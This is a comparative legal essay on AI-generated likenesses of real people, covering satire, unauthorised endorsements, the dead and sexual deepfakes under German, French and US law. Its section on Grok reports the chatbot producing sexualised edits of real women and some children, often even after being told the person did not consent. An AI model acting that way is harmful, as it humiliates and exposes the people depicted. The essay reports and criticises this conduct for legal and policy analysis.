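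The lighter treatment covers only works that are "evidently" satirical, so a clip that viewers cannot recognise as satire does not get it. Such clips most need a prominent label, but their makers are also the least willing to add one. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, explained why in a 2022 brief to the US Supreme Court supporting Anthony Novak, an Ohio man whom police had arrested for parodying their Facebook page. It argued that parody works because readers briefly take it for the real thing, and that a disclaimer at the top ruins the effect.

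Parody labels can also get lost when people share a work. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber, posted a fake campaign advertisement with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice and labeled it a parody. Elon Musk then shared it with his far larger audience without saying it was a parody. California passed a law that would have required large written disclaimers on election parodies, but a federal judge blocked most of it within weeks, noting that the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

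Under the NO FAKES Act, labeling a replica as fake is not a defense. The case for this rule is strongest when a company clones a singer's voice to release a new song, because listeners who know the song is fake can still play it instead of hers. The rule makes much less sense for a political clip, where the main danger is that people believe it.

### The dispute over the NO FAKES exclusions

Since the Act would not accept a label as a defence, satirists would depend on its exclusions for speech. The version that the U.S. Senate committee reported in June 2026 would exclude a digital replica if one of these descriptions fits its use:

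- It appears in a genuine news, public affairs or sports report, and is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it.
- It represents the person in a documentary, historical or biographical work, "including some degree of fictionalization". This does not apply if viewers would get the false impression that the work is authentic and that the person took part. Special limits apply to songs set to film.
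- It serves "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", consistent with the public interest.
- It is fleeting or negligible.
- It advertises one of these works and is relevant to the work's subject.

None of the exclusions would cover sexually explicit replicas.

Only the exclusion for documentaries and biographies depends on whether viewers are deceived. A satirical clip could in principle qualify for an exclusion even if it fooled people, which is more generous than the German rule in Sommer's case. But the satirist would have to convince a judge that the satire was "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest. *Hustler* might have had difficulty showing either about its fake advertisement.

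ArcaMax reported that Alex Padilla, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech when the bill advanced from committee by voice vote. Cruz voted for it there, but he blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September and objected again on 17 November. According to Raw Story, he asked in September whether the bill might cover the AI videos that President Donald Trump shares on social media, or satire from The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill posed no threat to free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it the most "ready-to-go" AI bill there was.

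Cruz's examples are weaker than they sound. The Onion's written articles fall outside the bill. Its doctored photographs could count as replicas, but a court would very probably treat them as satire. Some of Trump's videos would be closer cases. In September 2025 he posted one in which Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, insulted his own party in a cloned voice while fellow Democrat Hakeem Jeffries stood beside him in a cartoon sombrero. The sombrero makes it fairly clear that the video is a joke, and its target was a public dispute.

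The critics have a better argument about what happens before a court sees the clip. Mullin (2026) writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, that the bill would make it easier to suppress lawful speech. The foundation signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill in that form. The sponsors respond in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) that the exclusions follow recognised First Amendment protections and that the new counter-notice procedure protects speakers. Film studios, broadcasters, OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok also support the bill.

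The text gives speakers some protection, because anyone who demands a takedown without considering the exclusions in good faith counts as having knowingly misrepresented the facts. But a minister who hates the houseplant clip may sincerely believe that it is not genuine satire. To contest the takedown, the comedian would have to file a notarised counter-notice, make his case under penalty of perjury and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The minister could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to find out who the comedian is. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue it without anyone deciding whether the clip was satire.

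A studio with a legal department can manage the current procedure, but an anonymous comedian probably can't, and platforms would have little reason to take his side. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed a replica was satire. Extending the limit to cover satire would be a small change and would answer much of the critics' objection.

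### What a model can judge

Unlike a platform, a model can change a work before anyone sees it, and style is the easiest thing to change. If the minister appears as a puppet or a cartoon, hardly anyone will mistake the clip for news. The montage offence and the NO FAKES Act would then be very unlikely to apply, and the German objection to hidden alterations would no longer hold. A model should therefore be permissive about caricature, even when it is rude and unfair.

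For realistic work, the model has to estimate what a stranger would believe. The comedian's followers will expect a joke, so the model should consider a viewer who has never heard of him and sees the clip without its caption. Absurdity helps viewers recognize the joke, but less than the person writing it tends to think. German towns tax dogs, for example, so a houseplant tax is not so implausible.

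A model should also consider what would happen if some people believed the clip. A false report about houseplants would lead to little more than a press release from the ministry. If the clip showed the minister announcing that banks would close in the morning, people might queue at cash machines before anyone could correct it. A model should treat the two clips differently even if they are identical in style and equally satirical in intent.

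Context can help identify satire, but users can invent it, so the word "parody" at the end of a prompt is almost no evidence. A script with a punchline is decent evidence. The model can also check whether the joke has a connection to the person. The YouTuber who used the voice of Bruce Willis's dubbing actor told political jokes, but none was about the actor.

Blackburn's office cites a case with no signs of satire or art. The athletic director of a Baltimore high school was arrested and charged after using AI to fake a recording of the school's principal making racist remarks about students and staff. Nothing in such a recording is exaggerated, and the remarks could end a career. A model should refuse to make one, even if the user promises to label the file.

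The model should help with the houseplant clip. It could keep the press conference realistic and make the joke visible, for instance by having the minister swear in a potted fern as head of the tax office, with a clear AI mark across the frame. The comedian would lose the moment when his audience believes the clip is real. For The Onion, that moment is the whole point, and losing it does make some satire worse. Written satire can keep it, because readers have much less reason to believe a fake news article without a fake recording. The loss seems worth accepting for realistic video of a living politician.

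## Handling advertising and people who have died

If a garden centre ran the comedian's houseplant clip unchanged as an advertisement, the finance minister would have a much stronger claim, because a company would be using her face to sell plants. If she had died 15 years ago, any claim would belong to her family, and in some places they would have none. A model can't detect from the image it makes whether it will be used in an advertisement or whether the person shown has died.

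### Endorsements nobody gave

German, French and American courts normally let a person sue a company that, without her consent, presents her as recommending a product. The company takes something that other companies pay for and misleads customers about what she thinks.

In Germany, an advertiser who uses someone's picture without permission usually owes the customary licence fee. Bundesgerichtshof (2006) held that this applies even if the person would never have sold a licence or was not allowed to sell one. The Basic Law bars federal ministers from other paid work, for example, but a minister can still claim the fee. Otherwise advertisers would pay nothing to use the faces of people who refuse all advertising.

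The rule can also apply to material that looks like journalism. A German television magazine once posted pictures of four presenters on Facebook and said that one of them had to retire because of cancer. Readers had to click to find out which one. The quiz show host Günther Jauch was among the four, but he was healthy. In 2021 the Bundesgerichtshof upheld an award of €20,000 to him as a notional licence fee, because the magazine had used his face only to attract clicks. Corke (2021), in *Germany's Federal Court of Justice gives weight to celebrity consent*, concludes from this case and a similar one that someone with a public career still has the rights in his own image.

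Under California's statute, an advertiser who knowingly uses someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without consent owes actual damages or $750, whichever is higher, plus any profits from the use not already counted in the damages. To establish those profits, the person only has to prove the advertiser's gross revenue from the use, and the advertiser must prove its costs. Courts can add punitive damages. The loser pays the winner's legal fees, even if the loser is the person who sued.

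The website gen-ai.news (2026) reports, in *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him*, that the basketball player is suing the developers of a betting app over generated pictures of him in their marketing. If his allegations are true, this should be about as easy as likeness cases get.

### The two interests in French law

French lawyers distinguish a person's personal interest in not being shown against their will from their economic interest in selling their image. In January 2008 the airline Ryanair printed a newspaper advertisement with a photograph of President Nicolas Sarkozy and Carla Bruni, who were about to marry. In a speech bubble, Bruni said that with Ryanair her whole family could come to the wedding. The couple sued, and a Paris court awarded Sarkozy one euro and Bruni €60,000.

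Ryanair used a photo of Carla Bruni and Nicolas Sarkozy in an advertisement without their permission. Bruni had been a professional model, so her image had a market price and she could show what the airline should have paid. Sarkozy asked for only one euro, so the case does not show how much a politician could get.

Contracts can also cover the economic interest. In a 2005 decision on pop-star calendars, the Versailles Court of Appeal accepted that a record company could acquire commercial rights in a singer's image and enforce them against a competitor. The American court in *Haelan* reached a similar result for baseball cards. The personal interest stays with the singer, who can still object if the company uses her picture in a humiliating way.

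### When an advertisement is also a joke

Oskar Lafontaine resigned as German finance minister on 11 March 1999, after less than five months in office. Ten days later the car-leasing company Sixt ran newspaper advertisements with portraits of 16 members of the government. It had crossed out Lafontaine's face, but readers could still recognise him. In the caption, Sixt said it also leased cars to employees on probation. Lafontaine demanded 250,000 marks, about €128,000, and two lower courts awarded him €100,000.

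The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Lafontaine's claim in 2006. It agreed with the lower courts that a person's interest normally prevails over an advertiser's, but thought the usual reasons for this did not apply. Sixt was not trying to transfer his popularity to its cars, and nobody would think he was recommending them. The advertisement commented satirically on a current political event and used a neutral portrait of him no larger than those of his colleagues. The judges also noted that only his financial interests were at stake, since the joke did not harm his reputation.

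A political joke is still political when a company pays for it. This holds for Sixt's joke about Lafontaine's resignation, even though Sixt was not a newspaper and cared about the resignation only because it drew attention to its cars. The court of appeal had ruled for Lafontaine because it found the advertising purpose clearly dominant, but Ehmann, a German law professor, also considers the final ruling for Sixt correct.

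Other courts have accepted similar jokes. After Prince Ernst August of Hanover got into several scuffles, the maker of Lucky Strike ran an advertisement that showed a crumpled cigarette packet and asked whether "Ernst" or "August" had done it. German courts refused him a notional licence fee, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in 2015. In 1997, a magazine's advertisements on New York city buses called it possibly the only good thing in town that Mayor Rudy Giuliani had not taken credit for. The transport authority removed them after his office complained. A federal appeals court sided with the magazine in 1998, mainly because the removal was a prior restraint.

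Neither of these advertisements contained a picture. Ryanair's did, and it joked about a couple's wedding, so a German court might well have ruled against the airline too. The garden centre's clip would probably fail the Lafontaine test because the comedian invented the houseplant tax, so the clip does not comment on any current event. A realistic depiction of the minister swearing in a potted fern could also make it look as though she had agreed to appear. If she had really proposed such a tax, the garden centre could make a cartoon about it with much less risk.

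### How a model could recognise an advertisement

Some requests are obviously for advertising. A user may ask for a slogan, a price or a "buy now" button, or may upload a logo. The developer may also know who the customer is. If a company has built an advertising tool on top of the model, nearly everything the tool produces will be an advertisement.

Often nothing in a request shows that the picture is for an advertisement. A café owner who wants a film actor on her poster could ask for a picture of him smiling with a plain white cup, and add her logo later. Checking the request would not catch this. An advertising platform such as Google Ads is more likely to catch it because it sees the finished advertisement and knows who paid for it.

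It is also easy to block too much. A filter that reacts to product names would block a marketing student's mock-up for a seminar, a journalist's illustration for an article about fake endorsements, and *Hustler*'s attack on Jerry Falwell, which took the form of a drink advertisement.

A more useful test is what a viewer would conclude from the picture. If the actor seems to be recommending, wearing or holding up an identifiable product, the model should treat the picture as an endorsement unless the context clearly shows otherwise. It should not do so if he is only walking past a shop. California's statute draws a similar line for sponsored material. Paid advertising next to a picture is not enough to require consent, which depends on how directly the use is connected with the advertising.

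The model can also ask whether the user has permission. A café owner may not know that she needs the actor's permission, and she is the one the actor would sue. Explaining this in a sentence would probably help her more than a bare refusal. If the model offers an invented customer instead, it should mention that since June 2026 New York has required advertisers to disclose such synthetic performers.

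### Germany: ten years, with a remainder

For ten years after a person's death, section 22 of the KUG requires anyone who wants to publish a portrait of them to get the relatives' consent. The relatives are the surviving spouse or partner and the children, or the parents if there is no surviving spouse, partner or child. The exceptions in section 23 still apply.

For most of the twentieth century, relatives could stop a publication but could not claim damages, because courts reasoned that a dead person cannot suffer a loss. This right was nearly useless against advertisers, whose campaigns were often over before the family heard of them. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999) allowed relatives to claim damages. Dietrich, the film star, died in May 1992, and the following year a Berlin producer staged a musical about her life. He let Fiat sell a "Marlene" version of a small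 Lancia with her picture and signature. The programme advertised a "Marlene Look" for a cosmetics company, which had supplied the show with make-up in return. A stand outside the theatre sold mugs, watches and telephone cards with her picture.

Dietrich's daughter, her only child and heir, sued. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the commercially valuable parts of the personality right pass to the heirs, who can claim damages if those parts are infringed. Griese (2000), in *Federal Supreme Court Increases Protection of Posthumous Personality Rights in Advertising*, notes that the court had never before awarded heirs compensation for such a use. The judges thought it unfair that any company could take the value Dietrich had built up while her family got nothing.

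Under the decision, the heirs may use the right only as the dead person wanted or would presumably have wanted, so they cannot license Dietrich's picture to a company she would have despised. They also cannot control works about her, so anyone may stage a musical about Dietrich and advertise it with her picture. The producer lost because customers could not see any connection between the musical and the car or the mugs.

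Marlene Dietrich's daughter later lost a case against the newspaper *Bild*, which had used a photograph of Dietrich in a television commercial for a supplement on contemporary history. According to Transblawg's *General Right of Personality* (2003), the court allowed this because Dietrich was an "absolute" person of contemporary history. German courts have since dropped that category, but they would probably reach the same result today because the commercial promoted information about her era.

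In its 1999 judgment, the court suggested a ten-year limit on the commercial rights but left the question open. It settled the question in October 2006, in a case about the actor Klaus Kinski, who had died in 1991. His heirs had objected to a website that used his name as its address to promote an exhibition about him. According to *Domains Named After Deceased Famous People* (Krohn, 2007), the court held that the heirs' commercial rights had expired after ten years and that heirs may not "control or even dictate" public discussion of a person's life and work.

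After the ten years, relatives can still act against serious distortions of a dead person's life, though this protection fades over time and they cannot claim damages. In 1989 the Bundesgerichtshof held that the painter Emil Nolde was still protected against forged signatures on watercolours, more than 30 years after his death. A convincing AI recording of a singer performing a song she never sang is much like a forged Nolde, at least if the publisher passes it off as genuine.

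### France: the family's own injury

In France the right to one's own image ends at death and does not pass to anyone. Relatives can sue only for an injury to themselves, as Rachel's family did in 1858. The Cour de cassation held in 2010 that they may object to a picture if it injures them personally by violating the memory of the dead person or the respect due to that person.

The best-known example is the photograph of the murdered prefect Claude Érignac, which *Paris Match* printed less than two weeks after his death in February 1998. His widow and children sued. The Paris Court of Appeal found that publishing the picture without their consent while they were in mourning had deeply hurt their feelings and so harmed their own private life. It ordered the magazine to print a statement that the family had not consented. The Cour de cassation upheld the order in 2000 but relied on human dignity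 instead. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights found, by five votes to two, that the order was compatible with freedom of expression.

The timing mattered a lot, because grief is strongest in the first weeks after a death. This dependence on timing makes the French approach flexible and rather unpredictable. A historian who prints the same photograph in 2050 will probably run no legal risk, but no French statute sets a date on which the risk ends.

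French law is also unclear on whether heirs inherit the economic interest in a person's image. In 1988 a court in Aix-en-Provence held that they do, in a case about the actor Raimu, who had died in 1946. The Cour de cassation has not clearly adopted this view, which fits badly with the rule that the image right ends when the person dies.

### The United States: it depends on where she lived

American states disagree about whether the right of publicity survives death and for how long. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that Elvis Presley's right had ended when he died. Tennessee, where he had lived, passed a statute in 1984 that made the right inheritable.

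Courts usually apply the law of the state where the person was domiciled at death. Marilyn Monroe died at her house in Los Angeles in 1962, but her estate had told the tax authorities that she was domiciled in New York. New York did not recognise posthumous publicity rights at the time, so in 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that her estate had none.

New York has since changed its law and now protects people with commercially valuable identities for 40 years after death, but only if they died on or after 29 May 2021. A separate provision covers digital replicas of dead performers, meaning people who acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. It originally applied to replicas in scripted films and live musical performances if the public was likely to think the performer or her heirs had authorised them, and a conspicuous disclaimer was enough to avoid liability. An amendment in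 December 2025 strengthened the heirs' right to consent, so a producer should no longer rely on a disclaimer.

California protects dead celebrities' likenesses for 70 years after their deaths, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* also reports. Since 2025 the state has required the heirs' consent for a digital replica in a film or sound recording, with minimum damages of $10,000 and exceptions for news, satire, biography and similar uses. Unusually, the rule covers anyone who "produces" the replica as well as anyone who distributes it. A developer whose model generates a film clip of a dead singer might therefore be liable before the user publishes it, although no court seems to have decided this.

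The table covers two requests involving a singer who died 15 years ago, in late 2011. One user wants her face in a headphone advertisement, and another wants a realistic AI replica of her to play a fictional character in a new film. In each American row, she was domiciled in that state when she died.

| Law | Protection after death | Headphone advertisement | AI role in a film |
|---|---|---|---|
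| Germany | Ten years, then only against serious distortion | Probably lawful | Probably lawful unless it degrades her or passes as genuine |
| France | None for her; relatives can sue for their own injury | Uncertain | Lawful unless it injures her relatives |
| California | 70 years | Needs her heirs' consent | Needs her heirs' consent |
| New York | 40 years, for deaths since 29 May 2021 | No claim, because she died too early | No claim, for the same reason |
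| Tennessee | Ten years, then for as long as commercial use continues | Depends on whether her heirs kept using her likeness | The same, subject to exceptions for expressive works |
| Florida, Texas, Indiana | 40, 50 and 100 years | Needs her heirs' consent | Usually needs no consent |

The pending NO FAKES Act would add a federal likeness right. The version introduced in April 2025 gave heirs this right for ten years after the person's death. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they were actively using the likeness.

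A model cannot be expected to determine where a singer was domiciled, and even her estate may have given conflicting accounts. For advertising, a practical rule is to require a licence from the estate for 70 years after her death, in every country. This would block some advertisements that are lawful in Germany, but companies have many other ways to advertise their products. The same rule is reasonable for realistic new performances, which can compete with the recordings her family still sells.

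A pending case may show how much of this the developer is responsible for. In November 2026, Elvis Presley's estate sued the music generator Suno in California over his name, image and likeness as well as copyright, according to Henderson (2026), *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*.

These American rules do little for ordinary people. California's posthumous right covers only people whose identity had commercial value, which would exclude a retired nurse. In Germany, her husband and children could object for ten years after her death. More often, though, relatives request the depiction. O'Grady (2026), in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports on a panel with Stacey Wales, whose family used AI to depict her late brother making a statement in court. The words came from the family, and nobody can check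 whether he would have chosen them. A model should normally help a grieving family make a private video, but anything that presents invented words as a dead person's testimony needs a clear label.

### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

When Sora launched in September 2025, its opt-in rule protected only the living. According to Futurism, OpenAI's safety documentation had promised measures to block depictions of public figures, but these did not cover the dead. Users soon made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams, and the comedian George Carlin's daughter said she was getting emails about such videos every day.

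OpenAI told Axios that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, and that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use their likeness. *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (Axios, 8 October 2025) reported that the company had not explained what "recently" meant.

Videos of King, who was murdered in 1968, tested that limit. Users made videos of him stealing from a grocery store, fleeing from the police and acting out racist stereotypes. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop, and his estate complained. On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate announced in a joint statement that the app would block depictions of him. The statement, quoted in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), again mentioned free speech but gave public figures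 and their families ultimate control, and it omitted the word "recently". It was not clear how OpenAI would tell a public figure from a historical one. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* notes that families still had to ask for a block.

Likeness law would have given Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate only part of this. In a 1982 case about a company that sold plastic busts of King, Georgia's highest court held that his right of publicity had survived his death. But the busts were merchandise, and most of the Sora videos were not used to sell anything. A German court would have treated his commercial rights as long expired and considered only whether the videos seriously distorted his life.

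### How much control an estate should have

The families have a fairly strong case. If a fake video shows a dead man robbing a shop, he cannot deny it, nobody in the United States can sue for defaming him, and his children have to watch it. Bernice King wrote that many of the videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., "never rose to the level of free speech" and were just foolishness. It is hard to see what a fake video of him shoplifting adds to anyone's understanding of him.

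But families also have money and reputations to protect, and they can use a veto to block serious work as easily as foolish work. When Ava DuVernay made the film *Selma*, she had to write new speeches for King because his estate had already licensed the film rights in the real ones to another studio. That dispute concerned copyright, but an estate with full control over his likeness could have stopped the film altogether if she had used a replica of him. The heirs of a dictator would have the same veto as the heirs of a civil rights leader. Kennedy's family could stop a teacher from using an animated Kennedy to explain the Cuban missile crisis.

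OpenAI's first idea, a stronger veto over depictions of the recently dead, was better than its second. Its only flaw was that it didn't specify a number of years, and the ten years in German law would work. That number is arbitrary, but a developer can publish it, and it roughly matches the period when the family's grief is most acute. During those years, the model could decline realistic invented scenes if close relatives object, while still allowing cartoons, written portrayals and well-supported historical reconstructions. Afterwards, relatives would keep a general veto only over advertising and new performances.

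This would not have brought back the worst videos of King. A model can refuse to generate realistic footage of a real man committing invented crimes or acting out a racist stereotype, regardless of when he died or whether his estate has complained. It could still help a pupil who wants a drawn version of King to explain the Montgomery bus boycott. A block on every depiction of him would prevent that.

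## Refusing sexual and intimate depictions

If a user asks for a realistic nude picture of a colleague who has not agreed to it, few of the usual excuses apply. It makes little difference whether she is famous or in the news, or whether he labels the picture as fake. If he shared it, she would have a strong claim in Germany and France, and he would probably have committed a federal crime in the United States. The three countries' laws differ on whether making the picture is illegal even if he never shares it, and on whether a public interest or an obvious joke can excuse it.

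German courts place sexuality in the intimate sphere, where they hardly weigh competing interests. A fake nude of a woman fits this idea imperfectly because it reveals nothing true about her body. But it would humiliate her even if all her colleagues knew it was fake, which is a reason not to treat it simply as a lie under defamation law.

Merely keeping an intimate picture of someone can injure them. In 2015 the Bundesgerichtshof ordered a photographer to delete intimate pictures of his former girlfriend, although she had agreed to them at the time. It held that her consent had lasted only as long as the relationship, and that keeping the pictures gave him power over her. A model that generates a nude of a real person gives its user similar power over that person, even though they never posed for the picture.

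### Germany: a gap and a bill

Section 184k of the German Criminal Code covers secret pictures taken up skirts and down necklines. Criminal law scholars Hoven, Friedrich and Schooltink (2026) argue that the legislature responded only to this practice and ignored comparable wrongs.

Section 201a punishes sharing a picture that could seriously damage someone's reputation, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers generated pictures. *Expertise zur Kriminalisierung nicht einvernehmlicher sexualisierender Deepfakes* (Schmidt, 2025), an opinion commissioned by the victim support organisation HateAid, concludes that neither section covers sexual deepfakes of adults. *Wie kann das Strafrecht Persönlichkeitsrechte vor Deepfakes schützen* (Möller, 2025), a student paper, reports that most scholars would apply section 201a to deepfakes. Those who disagree rely on the constitutional rule that criminal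 statutes must be precise. The offence in the KUG can still be used, but it treats a fake nude much like an ordinary photo shared without permission.

The federal cabinet adopted a bill on digital violence on 7 October 2026, which Bundesregierung's *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt* (2026) presents as closing such gaps. According to Köver (2026), in *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden*, it would punish anyone who does any of the following:

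- makes or shares sexualised pictures of another person without consent, including deepfakes
- secretly films people naked in places such as public saunas and changing rooms
- makes, shares, possesses or knowingly accesses videos of a rape
- runs a fake account in someone else's name that could seriously damage that person's reputation

Making a sexual deepfake would therefore be a crime even if nobody else saw it. The cabinet added the offence on fake accounts after the actress Collien Fernandes pointed out that the first draft, from April, would not have covered her case. She says fake profiles in her name sent men pornographic material.

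On 20 November the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, supported the bill in principle but asked for harsher penalties. Köver (2026) reports in *Bundesrat will strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses* that the bill sets a maximum of two years in prison for making or sharing intimate pictures without consent, and that the states want five. The Bundestag has not yet passed the bill.

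EU Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women requires Germany and other member states to criminalise central forms of digital violence by 14 June 2027 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1385 zur Bekämpfung von Gewalt gegen Frauen*). It demands punishment for sexual deepfakes only when someone makes them available to the public and this is likely to cause serious harm. The German bill would also punish making them. Germany is behind in other areas. *Wie weit ist Deutschland beim digitalen Gewaltschutz?* (Köver, 2026) found in August that new offences were under way but that the coalition had planned little on other points.

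### What critics say about the bill

Most of the published criticism concerns the April draft, and the sharpest disagreement is about punishing people before they share anything. *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des zivilrechtlichen und strafrechtlichen Schutzes* (2026), by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, calls an offence of preparing a sexual deepfake unnecessary and unconstitutional. Deutscher Frauenrat (2026), an umbrella group of women's organisations, welcomes the decision to punish both making and sharing such images. DAV (2026), the German Bar Association, likes the idea of a single offence for sexualised pictures but finds parts of the draft disproportionate. The photographers' association FREELENS supports the draft's aim but worries about side effects on professional photography.

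The judges' objection to prison is reasonable, because jailing someone over a picture that never left his phone is a serious step, and proving the offence would often require searching the phone. The objection is much weaker against a developer's refusal to generate the picture, which punishes nobody and requires no search.

Another complaint is that the bill would cover too little. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, warned that sexualised pictures without nudity might escape the offence, a gap it called the "Grok gap" after xAI's chatbot. The cabinet's version does cover recordings made to sexualise clothed intimate body parts, for instance by zooming in on them. Köver describes this as a rule against voyeurs, so it is unclear whether it would cover a generated picture of a colleague in a bikini.

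Weizenbaum-Institut's *Gesetz gegen digitale Gewalt* (2026), a research institute's response to the cabinet's version of the draft law, argues that victims should not have to bring private prosecutions over sexual deepfakes. It also argues that they should be able to get information about the culprit after serious intrusions that are not crimes, such as disclosing someone's sexual orientation online. Deutscher Juristinnenbund (2026), an association of women lawyers, objected that the April draft focused on individual offenders and did too little to stop material from spreading. The cabinet has since added a right to have platforms delete unlawful content.

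### France: a label is no excuse

Since May 2024, Article 226-8-1 of the French Penal Code has made it a specific offence to share a sexual montage of a person with the public or a third party without the depicted person's consent. The same applies to sexual content that an algorithm generated from the person's image or speech. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, or three years and €75,000 if the offender published the content online.

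Article 226-8-1, on sexual deepfakes, has no exemption for fakes that are obvious or disclosed, unlike article 226-8, which covers other deepfakes. The difference makes sense because the woman in a sex video is still on display even if viewers know from a label that the scene never happened. The Bundesrat used similar reasoning when it proposed a deepfake offence, arguing that labelling duties alone do not do justice to the injury (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

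Under French law, a developer that delivers a picture to a user arguably shows it to a third party, so waiting to see whether the user publishes it would not protect the developer. The exemption for obvious fakes does not cover sexual ones. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent, and no French court seems to have decided whether delivery to a user counts as showing the picture to a third party.

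### United States: a federal crime with conditions

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of identifiable people online without their consent. It covers genuine pictures and "digital forgeries", which a reasonable person could not distinguish from genuine ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

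- The defendant knowingly published it without her consent.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum is two years in prison. Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate crime, but making one and keeping it is not.

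Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms built around user content to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Civil liberties groups fear that platforms will delete whatever anyone reports. Their worry is reasonable because the Act has no counter-notice procedure like the one in the NO FAKES Act.

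The public-concern element has no equivalent in article 226-8-1. A 2021 California case about genuine photographs suggests how far that element might reach. A Los Angeles judge dismissed Katie Hill's lawsuit against the *Daily Mail* over nude photographs of her, reasoning that they bore on her character and fitness for office as a congresswoman. A fake nude is not evidence of anyone's fitness for office, and the decision is hard to defend even for genuine photographs, since the newspaper could have described them instead of publishing them.

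Most US states have their own laws on sexual deepfakes. California lets the person depicted sue, rejects disclaimers as a defence, and specifies that material is not newsworthy merely because that person is a public figure. The pending NO FAKES Act would be stricter because its speech exclusions do not cover sexually explicit replicas, so a defendant would have to rely on the First Amendment itself.

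### What happened with Grok

In late December 2025, X made it much easier for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Users soon asked it to show real women, and some children, in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the result in a public reply, so the pictures were published as soon as they were made.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group did not look at the prompts, so its figure includes pictures of invented people and perhaps of some people who had consented. AI Forensics, a European research organisation, analysed a separate set of 20,000 pictures from the week after Christmas and found that just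 over half showed people in minimal clothing. Neither figure is a count of victims, but even a small fraction of three million would be many pictures.

On 9 January 2026, X restricted the image tools in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but it also amounted to charging for the abuse. Five days later, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts, often after the reporters had told it that the person pictured did not consent.

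Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began one into xAI two days later. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. In February, French investigators searched X's Paris offices, and Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry under the GDPR. In May, EU negotiators agreed to add AI systems that make such pictures to the practices banned by the AI Act. Härtlein (2026), who works at a research unit on AI and robot law in Würzburg, writes that the Grok scandal and the Fernandes case made it impossible to treat deepfakes as a marginal problem.

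The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not have covered many of these pictures, because it requires nudity or sexual conduct. A developer that copied the statute's definition would have allowed much of what caused the outrage. A better test is whether an edit undresses a real person or puts them in a sexual pose. This test would allow a picture of an Olympic swimmer in a swimsuit at the pool.

### Claimed exceptions for adults

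The simplest policy is for a general-purpose model never to make realistic nude or sexual depictions of identifiable people, whatever reason the user gives. Its main advantage is that users cannot get these depictions by lying. If the rule had exceptions, some liars would succeed, and the person depicted could not undo the result.

Consenting adults have the best claim to an exception. A professional nude model, for example, might want generated pictures of herself for her subscribers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish people who publish forgeries of themselves. California accepts consent to sexual deepfakes only in a signed, plain-language agreement that describes the material, and normally gives the person three business days to withdraw. A service with identity checks, contracts and a way for her to approve each picture could meet that standard. A general chatbot that receives a photograph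 and the words "this is me" cannot, because a former partner could type the same thing. The chatbot would be wrong to refuse the model, but she can use a specialised service, while a woman whose former partner lied has no comparable way to avoid the harm.

Refusing intimate depictions of real people should interfere little with medical uses. A surgeon may want to show a patient how her body could look after a breast reconstruction, which is neither sexual nor unwanted. That image should be made with a clinical product, where the hospital has recorded her consent. For teaching, a general model can draw anatomy that isn't based on a real person.

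News reporting is an even weaker reason for an exception. A reporter covering the Grok affair can describe the pictures or blur them so that the victims can't be identified. Generating a new nude of a real person would provide no evidence of what happened and would create another victim.

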